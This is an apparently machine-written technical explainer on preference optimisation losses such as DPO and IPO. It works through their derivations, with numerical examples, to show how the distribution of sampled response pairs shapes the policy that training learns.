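# Correcting preference optimisation losses for the sampling distribution: IPO, SPPO and their variants

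## What are preference optimisation losses, and why does it matter where the responses come from?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A human rater or another model compares two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce the kind of response that wins. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to score responses, then trains the language model to write high-scoring ones. A preference optimisation loss is a formula for the language model's error on each pair, so the model can be trained directly on the comparisons without a reward model.

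Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the best known of these losses. Later losses include Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, and Self-Play Preference Optimisation (SPPO), which trains the model in rounds on its own responses. In many applications, the responses in the preference pairs come from a different model than the one being trained, and the effect of this depends on how the losses work.

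### The policy and its reference

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, the preferred one, y_w, and the other, y_l. The model in training is the policy, π, and π(y) is the probability that it answers the prompt with y. Because π(y) is a product of token probabilities, it is usually tiny, so calculations use its natural logarithm. The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model, usually the policy before preference training. The log-ratio of a response, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference policy.

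Training pursues two aims at once: responses that people prefer, and a policy that stays near its reference. Rafailov and colleagues give the reasons for the second aim. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and a policy free to chase the score can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual measure of nearness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y that the policy itself produces.

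Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, so the divergence is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19. It is zero when the two policies agree. With r(y) for the score of a response, RLHF maximises

the average of r(y) over the policy's responses − τ × KL(π‖π_ref),

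where τ, the regularisation strength, is the weight on staying close.

### From choices to the DPO loss

Raters supply choices, so a loss needs a rule that links choices to scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of preferring y to y′ depend on the difference in their scores alone:

p(y≻y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

A score lead of 0 gives a response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. No scores can represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that scores can also fail to represent preferences that form a consistent ranking. If raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, the model implies that they choose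 A over C 88 per cent of the time. If they do so only 75 per cent of the time, their ranking is still clear, but no set of scores reproduces these percentages, even with a larger network.

DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where the partition function Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = τ log π_opt(y)/π_ref(y) + τ log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains is the log-ratio gap, the log-ratio of y_w minus that of y_l. DPO trains the policy to make the recorded choices as likely as possible:

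DPO loss = −log σ(τ × log-ratio gap).

Here is one pair in (invented) numbers, with τ = 0.1.

| Response | log π | log π_ref | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred, y_w | −42 | −44 | +2 |
| Other, y_l | −39 | −38 | −1 |

The gap is 2 − (−1) = 3, and multiplying it by τ gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the implied chance that a rater prefers y_w is 57 per cent and the loss is 0.554. At the start of training, the policy and reference are identical, so every gap is 0 and every loss is 0.693.

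The policy in this example still gives y_l about twenty times the probability of y_w. A positive gap means only that the ratio of y_w's probability to y_l's is higher than it was under the reference policy. The loss would be the same if both of the policy's log-probabilities were 3 lower, at −45 and −42. The log-ratios would then be −1 and −4, the gap would still be 3, and the preferred response would be less likely than under the reference policy. Wills and colleagues note that both responses can lose probability. That probability must go to responses outside the pair, and the loss on this pair does not measure their quality.

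Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l in proportion to σ(−τ × gap). This factor is 0.43 for the pair above, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. It approaches 1 for pairs that the policy orders badly, so the worst mistakes get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

### The same gap in other losses

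Nothing in the log-ratio gap is special to the logistic function. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the whole family as

the average of f(τ × log-ratio gap) over pairs from μ,

where f is a convex function that slopes downwards at zero, and μ is the sampling distribution, the distribution that the responses in the pairs come from. A logistic f gives DPO. A squared f gives IPO, up to constant factors, and a hinge gives SLiC, a method that penalises a pair until its gap reaches a set margin. The table applies each to four values of the scaled gap.

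| Loss | f(t) | t = 0 | t = 0.3 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^−t) | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (t − 1)² | 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − t) | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The losses differ once a pair is well separated. DPO keeps widening the gap, but more and more weakly. SLiC stops widening it at 1, and IPO narrows it if it exceeds the target. In a summarisation task, however, Tang and colleagues found much the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence for every f they tried, as long as they tuned τ separately for each. The remaining part of the formula to consider is μ.

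### Who wrote the responses

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback*, a widely used public dataset, from a pool of 17 models ranging from GPT-4 and Llama-2 chat models down to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each of 63,967 instructions, they picked four models at random, collected their answers and had GPT-4 score them. A later version of the dataset keeps two answers per instruction. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, trained a Mistral model and a Llama-3 model on these pairs, of which there are about 63,000. Neither model was in the pool, so the sampling distribution μ was a mixture of other models, some much more capable than the policy and some less. Their remedy, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), weights each pair by how likely its responses are under the current policy.

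DPO's standard recipe samples both responses from the reference policy, but Rafailov and colleagues expected users to prefer existing public datasets to collecting new comparisons. When the model that generated a dataset's responses was unavailable, they advised first training a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses. This reduces the mismatch between the reference policy and the original model but does not remove it.

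Preference pairs still often contain responses written by models other than the one being trained. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes pairs from stronger "teacher" models as the usual choice, and pairs from weaker models as a cheaper option when one response is clearly better than the other. One configuration in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), with a training set-up close to that of the small model OLMo2-1B, takes preferred responses from one fixed group of models and rejected responses from another. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if preferred and rejected responses come independently from a "good" and a "bad" source, Bradley–Terry scores always fit, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability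 under the bad one. Any feature that distinguishes the two sources then counts as quality, including mannerisms that no rater cares about.

### On-policy, off-policy, offline, iterative

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from anything else. It is offline when the dataset is complete before training starts, and online when new responses are added during training. Offline training can still begin on-policy. If the policy's starting checkpoint generated the fixed dataset, training is on-policy at the first step and becomes less so with every update.

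Iterative training lies in between. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse an iterative version of DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy writes a batch of response pairs, a labeller marks the better response in each pair, and training on that batch with the DPO loss produces the next policy. They note that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partly online because data arrives in batches, but many authors use "online" and "on-policy" interchangeably.

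The choice of μ has large effects, but not always in the same direction. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss throughout and changed only μ, from a fixed dataset to the current policy. Across four datasets, the online runs generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence, and their best results were higher.

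Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*. They compared training on UltraFeedback's responses with training on the model's own, using the same automatic labeller for both, and scored the trained models by their length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark.

| Model | Before training | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
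|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Training on its own responses improved Llama-3 three times as much as training on UltraFeedback's responses. It improved Zephyr less than half as much, and it made Phi-2 worse. But after a first round on UltraFeedback's responses, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second round on its own responses and only 3.0 from a second round on UltraFeedback's. Sun and colleagues infer that a weak model first needs the variety in other models' responses and benefits from its own once it has improved. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. The results are still evidence against the claim that on-policy data is always better.

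### The idea of an importance weight

Statistics has a standard correction for samples that come from the wrong distribution. Suppose outcome A is worth 10 and outcome B is worth 20, and we want their average value under a target distribution that gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.6. That average is 16. But the available samples come from a distribution that gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, so ten typical draws contain eight As and two Bs, and their average is 12.

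An importance weight is the target probability of an outcome divided by its sampling probability. The weights here are 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for A and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for B. Multiplying the value of each draw by its weight and averaging gives (8 × 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 3 × 20)/10 = 16, which is the average under the target probabilities. In preference training, the outcomes are responses or pairs of responses, and the value being averaged is the loss.

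### Two things the sampling distribution can affect

The source of the responses affects how much each error counts. The loss is an average over pairs from μ, so common kinds of pair have more influence than rare ones. This is harmless if the policy can fit every comparison at once, but otherwise it fits the common pairs at the expense of the rare ones. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number, which can raise the first response only by lowering the second. If most of the data compares the first response with the third, DPO raises the first, and the policy ends up favouring it over the second, which is the best of the three. If most pairs compared the first with the second instead, the same loss would move the policy the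 other way.

The pull towards the reference policy also depends on μ. In their work on the general form, Tang and colleagues show that when log-ratio gaps are small, a smooth loss contains a penalty on the squared gaps over pairs from μ, whereas the KL divergence corresponds to the same penalty over the policy's own responses. The loss therefore does not directly penalise a response that the policy has begun to favour if μ never produces it.

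The source of the responses also determines which opponent the policy learns to beat. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) define IPO's goal as maximising the win rate against μ minus τ times the KL divergence. A response's win rate against μ, written p(y≻μ), is the probability that a rater prefers it to a response drawn from μ, so μ is the opponent. Suppose one response beats a weak model's answers 95 per cent of the time and a strong model's 40 per cent of the time, while a second response beats them 80 and 60 per cent of the time. If nine in ten of the opponent's answers come from the weak model, the first response has the higher win rate, 90 per cent against 78. If nine in ten come from the strong model, the second has the higher win rate, 62 per cent against 46. This reversal cannot happen under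 the Bradley–Terry model, because a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against every opponent. When preferences do not fit that model, changing the opponent can change which response the policy should favour.

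## How is the IPO loss derived, and what does it assume about sampling?

IPO is a special case of a broader objective that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call ΨPO, after the Greek letter psi. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

the average of Ψ(p(y≻y′)) − τ × KL(π‖π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the sampling distribution μ, and Ψ is any function that does not fall as the preference probability rises. DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, so the objective becomes that of RLHF, which has the same optimum as DPO.

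### Replacing the log-odds

Log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to them, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.31. The second change counts more than five times as much, although it involves fewer than one rater in a hundred. At 100 per cent the log-odds are infinite and no finite penalty can balance them, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability, whatever the value of τ.

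Preferences in a dataset often look certain when they are not. If 80 per cent of raters prefer y, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected by this because its reward models underfit, which keeps their scores finite. Stopping DPO early also keeps the policy from becoming extreme, but then the number of training steps, rather than τ, controls the distance from the reference policy.

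IPO takes Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. The objective is then the policy's win rate against μ minus τ × KL(π‖π_ref). Because a win rate cannot exceed 1, the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves from π_ref even when every rater agrees.

### The optimal policy

A short calculation gives the policy that maximises this objective. Dividing the objective by τ and combining the logarithms turns it into

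log Z − KL(π‖π\*), where π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(p(y≻μ)/τ) / Z.

Log Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. This is the RLHF optimum with the win rate against μ in place of the reward.

The simplest case has two responses, equally likely under both μ and π_ref, and raters who always prefer y₁. Half the time the opponent drawn from μ is y₁ itself, which counts as half a win, so the win rate of y₁ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3/4. The win rate of y₂ is 1/4. Putting these into the formula gives

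π\*(y₁) = exp(3/(4τ)) / (exp(3/(4τ)) + exp(1/(4τ))) = σ(1/(2τ)).

This is 99 per cent for τ = 0.1, 62 per cent for τ = 1 and 52 per cent for τ = 5. DPO's optimum is 100 per cent for every τ.

One could train towards π\* with reinforcement learning, using the win rate as the reward, but that would require a separate model to estimate win rates. IPO avoids this with the same step as DPO. Taking the log-ratio of y under π\* and subtracting that of y′ cancels Z:

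log-ratio gap between y and y′ = (p(y≻μ) − p(y′≻μ)) / τ.

π\* satisfies such an equation for every pair of responses, so training can minimise the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs from μ. However, the win rates on the right-hand side are unknown, and the dataset holds only a single choice between y and y′.

### Why one label can replace two win rates

Let I be the label for a pair, equal to 1 if the rater prefers y and 0 if the rater prefers y′. IPO replaces the difference in win rates with I, which is wrong for a single pair. In the two-response case, the difference in win rates for the pair (y₁, y₂) is 1/2, but the label is always 1. The discrepancy can matter more when preferences form a cycle. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, with equal margins and equal sampling, all three win rates are 1/2. Every difference is therefore zero,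 yet most labels for the pair (A, B) favour A.

Proposition 3 of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues shows that these errors cancel over the whole distribution of pairs. Write u(y) for the log-ratio of a response and v(y) for its win rate against μ, so that the gap is u(y) − u(y′). The two losses to compare are

(A) the average of (gap − (v(y) − v(y′))/τ)²

(B) the average of (gap − I/τ)².

Expanding the squares gives three terms in each loss. The average of gap² is the same in both. The squared targets differ, but they do not depend on the policy, so they do not affect training. The third term is −2/τ times the average of gap · (v(y) − v(y′)) in loss A, and −2/τ times the average of gap · I in loss B. The proof has to show that these two averages are equal.

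For loss A, the product has four parts:

u(y)v(y) − u(y)v(y′) − u(y′)v(y) + u(y′)v(y′).

Both responses come from μ, so the first and last parts have the same average, namely the average of u × v under μ. The draws are also independent, so the average of u(y)v(y′) is the average of u times the average of v. The average of v is exactly 1/2, because two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win against each other. Each middle part therefore subtracts half the average of u, and the total is

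the average of (2v(y) − 1) × u(y).

For loss B, the product is u(y)I − u(y′)I. With y fixed, the average of I is the win rate v(y), because y′ is a fresh draw from μ. With y′ fixed, the average of I is 1 − v(y′), because a label of 1 is a loss for y′. The first term therefore has the same average as u × v, and the second has the same average as u × (1 − v). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the average of (2v(y) − 1) × u(y) again, which completes the proof.

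In the cycle, labels that favour A over B raise u(A), and labels that favour C over A lower it by the same amount, so their effects cancel across opponents. This cancellation requires the gap to be one number for y minus one number for y′. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the step also requires the reward to be a win rate and would generally fail for other rewards. The distribution μ is often the reference policy, but it need not be. It can be the current policy, which is the starting point for online versions of IPO.

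### The final loss

Each recorded choice supplies two terms, one for each order of the responses. With y_w first the label is 1, and with y_l first it is 0. Writing the gap as that of y_w over y_l, the average of the two terms is

½ × [(gap − 1/τ)² + gap²] = (gap − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is a constant, which leaves the IPO loss:

the average of (gap − 1/(2τ))² over recorded pairs.

The two-response case confirms the target, because y₁ wins every informative pair and the loss is therefore smallest when the gap is 1/(2τ). With a uniform reference policy, this means π(y₁) = σ(1/(2τ)), as before.

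Every label sets the same target for the gap, 1/(2τ) in favour of the preferred response, whether raters are nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. The fitted gap reflects strength of preference through disagreement among the labels. If 80 per cent of raters prefer y, four-fifths of the labels have a target of 1/(2τ) and one-fifth have a target of −1/(2τ), so the best fit for that pair alone is the average, 0.6/(2τ). The gaps are also linked, because the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. The policy is the least-squares fit to all the labels under this constraint.

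A loss of zero does not guarantee that the policy prefers the winner. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows this for pairs on which the reference policy strongly favours the loser. In the earlier DPO example, the loser starts with a lead of 6 in log-probability. With τ = 0.1, IPO's target gap of 5 reduces that lead to 1, so y_l is still 2.7 times as likely as y_w. The loss can also do harm where the reference policy is already good. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) observes that, for almost any set of preferences, moving away from the reference policy can reduce both the IPO and DPO losses, even on prompts where that policy was ideal.

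A smaller τ raises the target, 1/(2τ), and so corrects more of these pairs. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the policy orders every pair correctly only if 1/(2τ) outweighs the reference policy's bias on all of them.

### Pairs of the best and worst responses

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, state the sampling assumption that both responses are independent draws from μ. Many developers instead sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst.

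Two steps of the proof fail when each pair consists of the best and worst of the same eight responses. A response's opponent is no longer an independent draw from μ, so the response's average label is no longer its win rate against μ. Shuffling the order within each pair gives both positions the same distribution, but it does not make the responses independent.

For example, suppose μ produces response A half the time and responses B and C a quarter of the time each, and raters always prefer A to B and B to C. The win rates against μ are 0.75, 0.375 and 0.125. The table gives the gaps that minimise the IPO loss with τ = 0.1.

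| How the pairs arise | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent draws | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| Best and worst of eight draws | 4.8 | 0.2 |

With eight draws, about 90 per cent of pairs compare A with C, which keeps the gap between those two close to the target of 5. Pairs of A and B outnumber pairs of B and C by 25 to 1, so nearly all of that gap falls between A and B. The policy barely distinguishes B from C, although B wins every comparison between them. Changing τ cannot fix this, because it scales both gaps by the same factor. Datasets that take preferred responses from one group of models and rejected responses from another invalidate the same two steps.

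Selected pairs can still be useful if the goal changes. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, aim to imitate the best-of-n policy, which draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the best. They calculate the average log-ratio gap between the best and worst responses under that policy:

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

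They replace the target 1/(2τ) with this number, which is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8, so τ is no longer a free parameter.

However, matching the average gap does not make the trained policy identical to best-of-n. When n = 2, the best and worst draws are an ordinary pair, so Proposition 3 applies. A target of 1 means τ = 1/2. At the minimum of the loss, a response that loses to every other response then keeps about 31 per cent of its reference probability, whereas best-of-2 would almost never return it.

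Gui and colleagues tested their method on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using a reward model as the judge and eight samples per prompt. They added a term that trains the policy to imitate the best response, because the squared loss alone can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and tended to make very long answers more likely. The combined loss gave a better trade-off between win rate and change in length than ordinary IPO on the same best-and-worst pairs, at every regularisation strength they tried. Replacing the calculated target with other values generally lowered win rates or increased the change in length. This supports the calculated target, but much of the advantage over ordinary IPO comes from the added term.

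The most extreme pairs are not always best for DPO either. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 samples per prompt and compared ways of choosing the pair. Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean reward worked better than rejecting the one with the lowest reward.

### Responses that μ never produces

The derivation also needs μ to cover the right responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has exactly one minimum, π\*, if μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same set of responses and training considers only policies that do likewise. The loss is a quadratic function of the policy's logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. It contains the term

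μ(y) × μ(y′) × (logit of y − logit of y′)²

for every pair. The only direction in which all these terms stay flat is raising every logit by the same amount, which leaves the policy unchanged. There are therefore no other minima in which training could get stuck.

Chen and colleagues reach π\* by another route, which shows where coverage matters. They set the derivative of the label-based loss to zero, which gives one equation per response:

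μ(y) × (u(y) − the average of u under μ) = μ(y) × (p(y≻μ) − 1/2) / τ.

Dividing by μ(y) gives the log-ratio of π\*, up to a constant shared by all responses. If μ(y) is zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0 and does not constrain that response.

The counterexample of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues has three responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, while the sampling distribution μ gives y₁ and y₂ a half each and never produces y₃. The loss therefore determines only the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂). If raters always prefer y₁ to y₂ and both to y₃, and τ = 1, the objective is maximised only by the policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 48, 29 and 23 per cent. But a policy that gives y₃ 99 per cent also minimises the loss, as long as it splits the remaining 1 per cent between y₁ and y₂ in the ratio 1.65 to 1. Reweighting the pairs cannot help, because no pair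 contains y₃.

A language model gives almost every string some positive probability, so a μ made up of language models formally meets the condition. But a real dataset with two responses per prompt omits nearly every possible response, and what happens to the probabilities of the missing responses depends on how the network generalises from the ones it trained on. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The proof that IPO's regularisation always works therefore applies to the ideal loss with full coverage, and gives much weaker assurance about a finite dataset.

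### Small experiments against DPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared the DPO and IPO losses on bandit problems, which have no prompts and only a few possible responses. In one experiment the dataset held three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C and A beat C. They trained a policy with three parameters for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. For every τ they tried, DPO moved towards giving A all the probability. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as τ increased. At τ = 1, the policy that minimises the IPO loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 45, 32 and 23 per cent.

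The IPO paper describes a second experiment in which DPO drove the probability of a response with no recorded wins to zero. The dataset printed in the paper cannot produce this result, because it contains no comparison involving that response, so neither the DPO loss nor the IPO loss would push its probability down. The effect follows from DPO's loss if the response has lost at least once and never won.

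A larger test used 1,000 responses among which raters had no preference, and 1,000 random comparisons. Each response appeared in two comparisons on average, so many had only wins or only losses by chance. The correct policy was the uniform reference policy, and with a small τ both methods ended far from it. Raising τ brought IPO close to uniform but made little difference to DPO, which pushed some probabilities to numerical zero. With 100 responses, both methods approached the correct policy as comparisons were added, and IPO needed far fewer of them. However, the test favours IPO because the reference policy was the correct one, so stronger regularisation could only help.

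The last experiment used four responses with partly cyclic preferences. Each row of the table gives the probabilities that raters prefer its response to the response in each column. The final two columns follow from the formula for π\*, with uniform μ and π_ref.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Win rate against μ | IPO optimum, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12% |
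| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 4% |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 6% |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 78% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that IPO favoured y₄, which beats every other response, while DPO favoured y₁. They attribute the DPO result to y₁ beating y₂ 99 per cent of the time.

That explanation is doubtful. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, with enough data, DPO's log-ratios rank responses by their win rate against the sampling distribution, which IPO also maximises. With uniform sampling, DPO should therefore favour y₄ too, and solving its equations for this table gives y₄ more than 99.9 per cent of the probability at τ = 0.1. DPO could favour a different response if some pairs appear more often than others. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores and total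 wins give the same ranking when every pair is compared equally often, but notes that they may not otherwise. The reported difference may therefore come from uneven sampling or incomplete training. The dependable difference between the two losses is how far they move the policy from the reference policy.

None of these experiments involved a language model. Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs with language models, so the large differences in the bandit problems are a poor guide to how large the difference is in practice.

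## When does the sampling distribution change what is learned?

The IPO loss is a weighted least-squares fit, in which each pair of responses is weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights do not matter when the fit is perfect. A line that passes through every point is the best fit whatever the weights, but if no line does, the best fit depends on them. Similarly, if one set of scores reproduces all the preferences exactly, IPO learns the same policy from any data that link all the responses. Otherwise, the policy depends on how often each pair of responses is compared.

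### The condition for IPO

Let q(y,y′) be the probability that a comparison in the data puts y first and y′ second, and assume both orders are equally likely. Two independent draws from μ give q(y,y′) = μ(y)μ(y′), but q can also describe other ways of forming pairs, such as taking one response from each of two models. As before, u(y) is the log-ratio of response y.

The labels for a pair set opposite targets when raters disagree, and the average target is (p(y≻y′) − 1/2)/τ. Squared error around several targets equals squared error around their average plus a constant, so the IPO loss is, up to a constant,

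Σ q(y,y′) × [u(y) − u(y′) − (p(y≻y′) − 1/2)/τ]², summed over all pairs.

Setting its derivative with respect to u(y) to zero gives one condition for each response y:

Σ over y′ of q(y,y′) × [u(y) − u(y′) − (p(y≻y′) − 1/2)/τ] = 0.

Each bracket is the error in one gap. At the minimum, the errors between a response and those it is compared with sum to zero when weighted by how often each pair is sampled.

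If p(y≻y′) − 1/2 equals a score for y minus a score for y′, then dividing these scores by τ gives log-ratios that make every bracket zero and so minimise the loss for any q. The solution is also unique if a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other. If the data compare A with B and C with D but never compare responses across the two groups, the loss does not determine the difference in log-ratio between the groups.

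If no such scores exist, the policy that minimises the loss depends on q. A policy that minimised the loss for every q would have to meet the target for every pair, because q could concentrate on any one of them. Its log-ratios would then be such scores, contradicting the assumption.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, studied the same least-squares problem as a way to rank items such as films from incomplete ratings. They split pairwise preferences into a part that is a difference of scores and a cyclic part that no scores can represent. The fit keeps the first part and leaves the second as error. Changing the weights changes the split, so some of what was error under one q becomes a difference in scores under another. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the error to judge how far to trust the ranking, and it would also indicate how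 sensitive IPO is to sampling. Measuring it takes at least three responses per prompt, with every two compared, so it cannot be measured on a dataset with one pair per prompt.

### The condition for DPO

DPO's condition has the same form, with preference probabilities in place of gaps:

Σ over y′ of q(y,y′) × [σ(τ × (u(y) − u(y′))) − p(y≻y′)] = 0.

The first term in the bracket is the probability that the policy implies, and the second is the true probability. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes how training approaches this balance. A gradient step pushes a response up if its true win rate against the responses it is paired with in the data is higher than the policy implies, and down if it is lower.

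The brackets can all be zero at once only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, and in that case q has no effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that, even when the model fails, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same data. But that reward model's scores then depend on q, so the optimum does too.

Preferences that meet DPO's condition can still fail IPO's. In the earlier example that fits the Bradley–Terry model, raters prefer a to b and b to c 73 per cent of the time, and a to c 88 per cent. IPO's condition requires the margins above 50 per cent to be additive, so raters would have to prefer a to c 96 per cent of the time (50 + 23 + 23). IPO therefore depends on the sampling distribution even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

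IPO can rank a worse response above a better one if the pairs are not independent draws from one distribution. Suppose four responses have Bradley–Terry scores of 6 for c, 3 for a, 2.9 for b and 0 for d, and the data compare only a with c, c with d and b with d. Response a loses 95 per cent of its comparisons with the much stronger c, while b wins 95 per cent of its comparisons with the much weaker d. The three pairs form a chain, so IPO can meet all three targets. With τ = 0.1, it puts c ahead of a by 4.5, c ahead of d by 5.0 and b ahead of d by 4.5. It therefore puts b ahead of a by 4.0, although a is the better response. DPO correctly puts a ahead, by 1.

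### Three responses in order

The next example breaks both conditions. Raters prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, each 90 per cent of the time. The reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1, so IPO's target for each of the three gaps is 0.4/0.1 = 4. But the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two, so the three gaps cannot all be 4. The table shows IPO's compromise under two sampling distributions.

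| μ(a), μ(b), μ(c) | Gap a–b | Gap b–c | Gap a–c | Policy: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 93%, 6%, 0.4% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 68%, 31%, 1% |

The three errors must add up to the mismatch of 4, and least squares divides it in inverse proportion to how often each pair occurs. Under uniform sampling, each gap is off by a third of the mismatch. When c supplies 80 per cent of the responses, a and b make up only 6 per cent of the pairs of different responses, and the other two pairs make up 47 per cent each. The gap between a and b is then off by 80 per cent of the mismatch, which reduces it from 4 to 0.8.

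Win rates give the same result. When most opponents are c, a and b win mostly by beating c, which they do equally often. Their win rates are 0.86 and 0.78, and the difference divided by τ is 0.8. The probability that a beats b implied by DPO also falls, from 84 per cent under uniform sampling to 66 per cent, although raters choose a over b 90 per cent of the time in both datasets.

The smaller gap is correct if the developer wants the highest win rate against this μ, subject to the KL penalty. If the developer instead wants to beat a uniform mix of the three responses, the smaller gap is an error, which reweighting could remove because every pair occurs in the data.

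### Three responses in a cycle

In the ordered example, the sampling distribution changes how strongly the policy favours a, but in a cycle it changes which response the policy favours. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each 90 per cent of the time, again with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1. Under uniform sampling, every win rate is 1/2, so IPO leaves the policy uniform. The next table uses μ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which over-samples a.

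| Response | Win rate against μ | IPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.50 | 6% |
| b | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.22 | 0.3% |
| c | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.78 | 94% |

The policy puts about 94 per cent of its probability on c, the response that beats the over-sampled a. By symmetry, over-sampling b would put about 94 per cent on a, and over-sampling c would put the same share on b. When a is over-sampled, DPO also favours c, giving it more than 99.99 per cent.

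Neither more data from the same μ nor a larger network would change this, because the preferences alone do not determine a best response.

### Limited data and limited training

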